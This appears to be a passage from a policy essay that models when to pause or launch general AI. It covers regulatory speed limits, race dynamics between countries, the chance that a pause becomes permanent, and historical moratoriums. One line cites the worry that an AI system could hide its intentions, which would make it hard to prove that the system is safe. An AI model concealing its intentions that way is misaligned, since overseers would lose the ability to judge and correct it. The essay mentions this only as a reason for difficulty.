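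*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back down. The firm knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, but it is more willing to take risks because it receives extra gains from success or avoids some of the harm from failure.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It caps the firm at that level and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without tax or penalty.

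The reasoning is that a firm so willing to gamble will stay below the cap only if it has a strong reason to be careful, in which case society benefits from its caution too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by controlling the technology itself, whatever the firm privately knows. No other rule guarantees a better worst-case result. Among the rules that match this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. The same economists' earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on research up to a hard limit, and lets the limit move only when the regulator can also learn.

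For general AI, an adaptive speed limit would mean setting a maximum capability for the coming months and then reconsidering it, instead of fixing a launch date or the length of a pause. However, the guarantee depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator that greatly underestimated the danger would set the cap too high, and a firm that made the same mistake would develop AI up to that cap. The model also includes only one firm and assumes that it obeys. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the world may still be some way from needing any.

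### When a rival can launch first

Waiting keeps the choice open only if nobody else deploys general AI in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy it. The first to deploy pays for the investment and wins the whole prize if the system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, both countries suffer the same damage.

In older models of research races, enough uncertainty could lead both sides to wait. A failed leader lost only its own investment, so its failure didn't harm the follower. In Tan's model, the follower suffers the catastrophe too, so when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first, the expected damage is the same either way and cancels out.

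Suppose the investment costs 1 unit, the system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to each country. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is worth more than 1.25 units, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where each country deploys even though it expects a net loss. Doubling the damage to 200 raises the upper figure to 51.25 but deters neither country, because the lower figure stays at 1.25.

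Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of an existential catastrophe, would not slow the race unless they changed what the winner and loser receive. They could even speed it up if each country believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than expected would then give each a stronger reason to deploy first.

This result holds only if the rival is about to deploy anyway, because the model compares leading with following and omits the possibility that both countries hold back. If one country's restraint would make the other wait, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, the size of the damage matters again. Tan notes that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon models the choice before a race has begun, and finds that both sides could stably cooperate if the damage from misalignment exceeded the advantage of being first.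 Tan also compares the two countries' payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future work, so the model does not measure how much option value a race destroys.

The pressure to deploy comes from the prize. If both systems are equally dangerous, humanity's chance of survival is the same whichever country deploys today, so a government that cared only about survival would lose nothing by holding back. Tan therefore suggests sharing the prize. In the example, the countries would keep deploying too early unless the loser received at least about 49 percent of it. Another remedy is to have countries deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. To remove the pressure entirely, the deposit would have to be twice the damage to each country. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still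 help.

Monitoring could also restore some of the value of waiting, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind knows it has time to finish its tests. But Tan expects that a rival that discovers the leader is about to deploy will rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When people ignore bad results

Bostrom says that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Even without a rival, a government or company may have spent so much money and made so many promises after seven years of preparation that it launches its AI regardless of the evidence.

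In the example with a launch risk of 2 or 40 percent, launching after seven years regardless of the evidence gives humanity an 89 percent chance of success. That is better than launching today, but seven percentage points worse than setting a date 30 years away and keeping to it. The flexible plan beats the fixed date only if the chance that people would ignore a bad result is below about 11 percent.

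## Pauses that might never end

People might also ignore good safety results. A government could halt AI development until general AI is safer to launch, then keep the halt in place indefinitely even after researchers make it safer. A 23-year wait is worth planning only if humanity can still launch general AI at the end of it.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal limits on advanced AI that had no predictable end date and delayed its spread by more than ten years. He did not find a permanent ban particularly plausible. His main concern was that a pause meant to be short might be hard to end.

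### How a temporary halt could last

The most direct route to an indefinite pause is a law. Senator Bernie Sanders's draft ban on superintelligence included 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on the technology, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. A later Congress could repeal such a ban, but supporters of AI would need a majority to restart development.

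Strict rules could have the same effect without a formal ban. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where companies are still allowed to build plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the requirements. If AI companies had to prove that their systems were safe, he doubted that anyone could do so within decades, because a system might be hiding its intentions.

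Governments could also keep extending a short pause. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still to come, so people postpone the launch, and they do the same at the next date. This could happen even if nobody's preferences changed over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it if a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion.

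In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could also destroy the investment AI depends on. In wolajacy's view, progress comes from the long-run fall in the cost of computing, known as Moore's law, and from growing investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. Investors who lost confidence during a pause might not come back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone, which is why wolajacy thinks now may be the best chance humanity will ever have.

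That is a better argument for expecting a long delay than a permanent one. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, long before the AI boom. At that rate, computing power that costs $100 billion today would cost $1 billion in 13 to 20 years, and developers would have to persuade far fewer investors. AI funding has also recovered from two earlier slumps, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

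A pause can be the right choice even if a long slump follows. Suppose that in the main example a ten-year pause led to a twenty-year slump in which nobody did safety research. Humanity would still have a 93 percent chance of success, compared with 90 percent from launching today. The slump would do much more harm if the background hazard were rising steeply.

### Adding permanence to the model

Let λ (lambda) be the yearly chance, while a pause lasts, that it becomes permanent. If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, we can add λ to the background hazard in Binder's formula. Nobody has measured λ, so the 0.5 percent a year used here is only an illustration. In the main example, this value raises the combined hazard from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year and the stopping risk from 1 percent to 5.7 percent. The best wait falls from 23 years to about 6.

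A 0.5 percent annual chance adds up to about 11 percent over 23 years. Waiting that long would give humanity an 86 percent chance of success, which is worse than launching today. Waiting six years would give it a 91 percent chance.

A permanent halt may be less bad than extinction, though. Let v be the value of a future without general AI, as a share of the value of a successful launch. Waiting slightly longer gains r × p from research and loses (δ + λ) × (1 − p) to the two hazards. But humanity gets back λ × v of that loss, because it still has a future if the pause becomes permanent. Setting the gain equal to the net loss gives the stopping risk:

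p* = (δ + λ(1 − v)) / (r + δ + λ)

If a permanent halt is half as bad as extinction, v is 0.5 and the best wait is about 11 years. The table shows other values of λ.

| Yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent | Best wait if that is as bad as extinction | Best wait if it is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 16 years | 19 years |
| 0.5% | 6 years | 11 years |
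| 1% | About a month | 6 years |
| 2% | None | 1 year |

A higher launch risk justifies a longer wait, even when the pause might become permanent. If launch risk is 50 percent today, a 0.5 percent chance each year that the pause becomes permanent shortens the best wait for humanity from 39 years to 22. It shortens the best wait for people alive today only from about 9 years to 8, because in Bostrom's model they already face a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year.

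The table assumes that the danger of a pause becoming permanent is the same every year. If the danger grows as people get used to the pause, short pauses are much safer than long ones. If λ starts at zero and rises by 0.05 percentage points a year, the best pause lasts about eight years, and a one-year pause has almost no chance of becoming permanent.

All the danger might instead come from starting a pause, for example if the first law created an agency that never gave up its powers. Such a one-off risk affects whether to pause but not how long the pause should last. In the main example, a 23-year pause would be worthwhile if that risk were below about 7 percent.

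### What a future without general AI is worth

wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". For humanity as a whole, this is true if the background hazard never falls towards zero. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, catastrophe is only a matter of time, so counting a permanent halt as badly as extinction would be about right.

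In the earlier example of a hazard that halves every century, humanity has about an 87 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. If humanity's future could also be about as good without general AI as with it, a permanent halt would be only 13 percent as bad as extinction. With λ at 0.5 percent, the best wait would then be about 19 years. Someone who thinks most of humanity's potential lies in very long lives or in settling other stars, and that only general AI can make these possible, would consider a permanent halt much worse.

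The best wait also depends on whether a "permanent" halt lasts forever. If safety research continued through a century-long halt that ended in a nearly safe launch, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of success, the same as from launching today. If every halt that λ covers were like this, the best wait would be about 20 years.

A pause that people extend because general AI is still too dangerous should not count towards λ, since under the model humanity should already wait. The harm comes from pauses that continue after they are no longer justified, and these may be hard to recognise if nobody can agree on how to show that a system is safe.

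### Other ways for a pause to fail

Bostrom lists 14 ways he thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The last is that the pause could become permanent. Most of the others would affect different parts of the timing model.

| Effect in the timing model | Examples from Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Launch risk rises | Work moves to less scrupulous developers, secret programmes or the army; an overhang builds up; a pause that comes too early makes people unwilling to pause again |
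| Safety progress slows | Box-ticking replaces real safety work; warnings that prove premature discredit those who gave them; AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers |
| Background hazard rises | A recession makes people more hostile to each other; countries accuse one another of cheating; existing AI stays dangerous for longer |
| The halt becomes permanent | A brief moratorium hardens into a ban; the system that enforces it moves the world towards totalitarianism |

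A single pause is unlikely to have all of these problems. If developers can cheat or move abroad, the pause may make the eventual launch more dangerous, but it is unlikely to last forever. Bostrom presents this as a dilemma for international agreements, because tight enforcement makes a pause more likely to become permanent and loose enforcement leaves development to the least cooperative states.

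He thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He also acknowledges that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

### Reasons to expect a restart

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay paused for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget it. She also questions why people today should trust themselves so much more than their successors to decide.

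Grace also argues that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" compared with those of too little. This depends on her first claim, because excessive regulation does little harm only if people can undo it. She admits that she may be missing something about the risk of never restarting. Her reply is also weaker against Bostrom's example of the swimmer who remembers why swimming is worthwhile but still doesn't get in the water.

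Barnett points out that countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though most would benefit from doing so, and that a country that broke a ban on AI and developed it alone could gain far more than any tax haven does. He thinks that even if a ban on making chips raised the cost of computing tenfold, continued progress in hardware might cancel the increase within about a decade. He concludes that only something like a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, although he is unsure of this.

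That makes a very long pause more frightening but less likely. One reader replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly end a pause rather than live under totalitarian rule, so campaigning for a pause would add little to the risk of such rule. Barnett thought a totalitarian world government was unlikely, but not extremely so. The worst case is a pause that leads to such a government, because people could then lose the power to end the pause.

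### End dates and conditions

A pause can also include conditions for ending it. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar condition for a single company, which would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. He concedes that keeping such a promise would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they are not used to doing.

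Both conditions end the pause if cooperation fails, but neither determines when to end it if cooperation succeeds, which is when it could last longest. Bostrom describes an alternative in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

A fixed date helps only if people keep to it. Anthropic's current training delay is due to end in January, but Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That condition makes sense for safety, but a government could use a similar one to extend a pause indefinitely. A law could make this harder by ending the pause automatically unless legislators voted to renew it.

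### Two earlier moratoriums

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The halt lasted about seven months, until scientists at a February 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The people who had stopped wanted to continue and had planned a meeting to decide how, and they could restart the safer experiments without proof that every experiment was safe.

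Germany's pause in nuclear power never ended. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government closed the country's oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months. That summer, parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. The accident strengthened an anti-nuclear movement that had existed for decades, and Germany had other sources of electricity. But other countries continued to build reactors, so the technology survived.

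AI resembles both cases. The companies that would have to pause would want to resume, as the biologists did, but public opposition could grow during a pause, as it did in Germany. If one country banned AI, development would probably continue abroad, as it did after Germany's ban. Only a worldwide halt could stop general AI for good, and neither case shows how long one would last.

### What would settle the question

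A systematic count of past moratoriums would be a better guide than a few famous examples. It would need to record how long each one lasted, whether it applied worldwide, how valuable the technology was, and whether the halt outlived the reasons for it. Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that later became law, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

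Even a good count might leave λ uncertain. Suppose historians found twenty comparable moratoriums that had lasted ten years each, and none had become permanent. If the true chance of a pause becoming permanent were 0.5 percent a year, that result would still have a 37 percent probability. To rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 600 combined years of pauses without a permanent one.

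The first AI pauses will provide more direct evidence. If companies and governments resume once they meet their stated conditions, and investors will still fund new models, λ is probably low, at least for short pauses. Repeated extensions for changing reasons would suggest that λ is higher.
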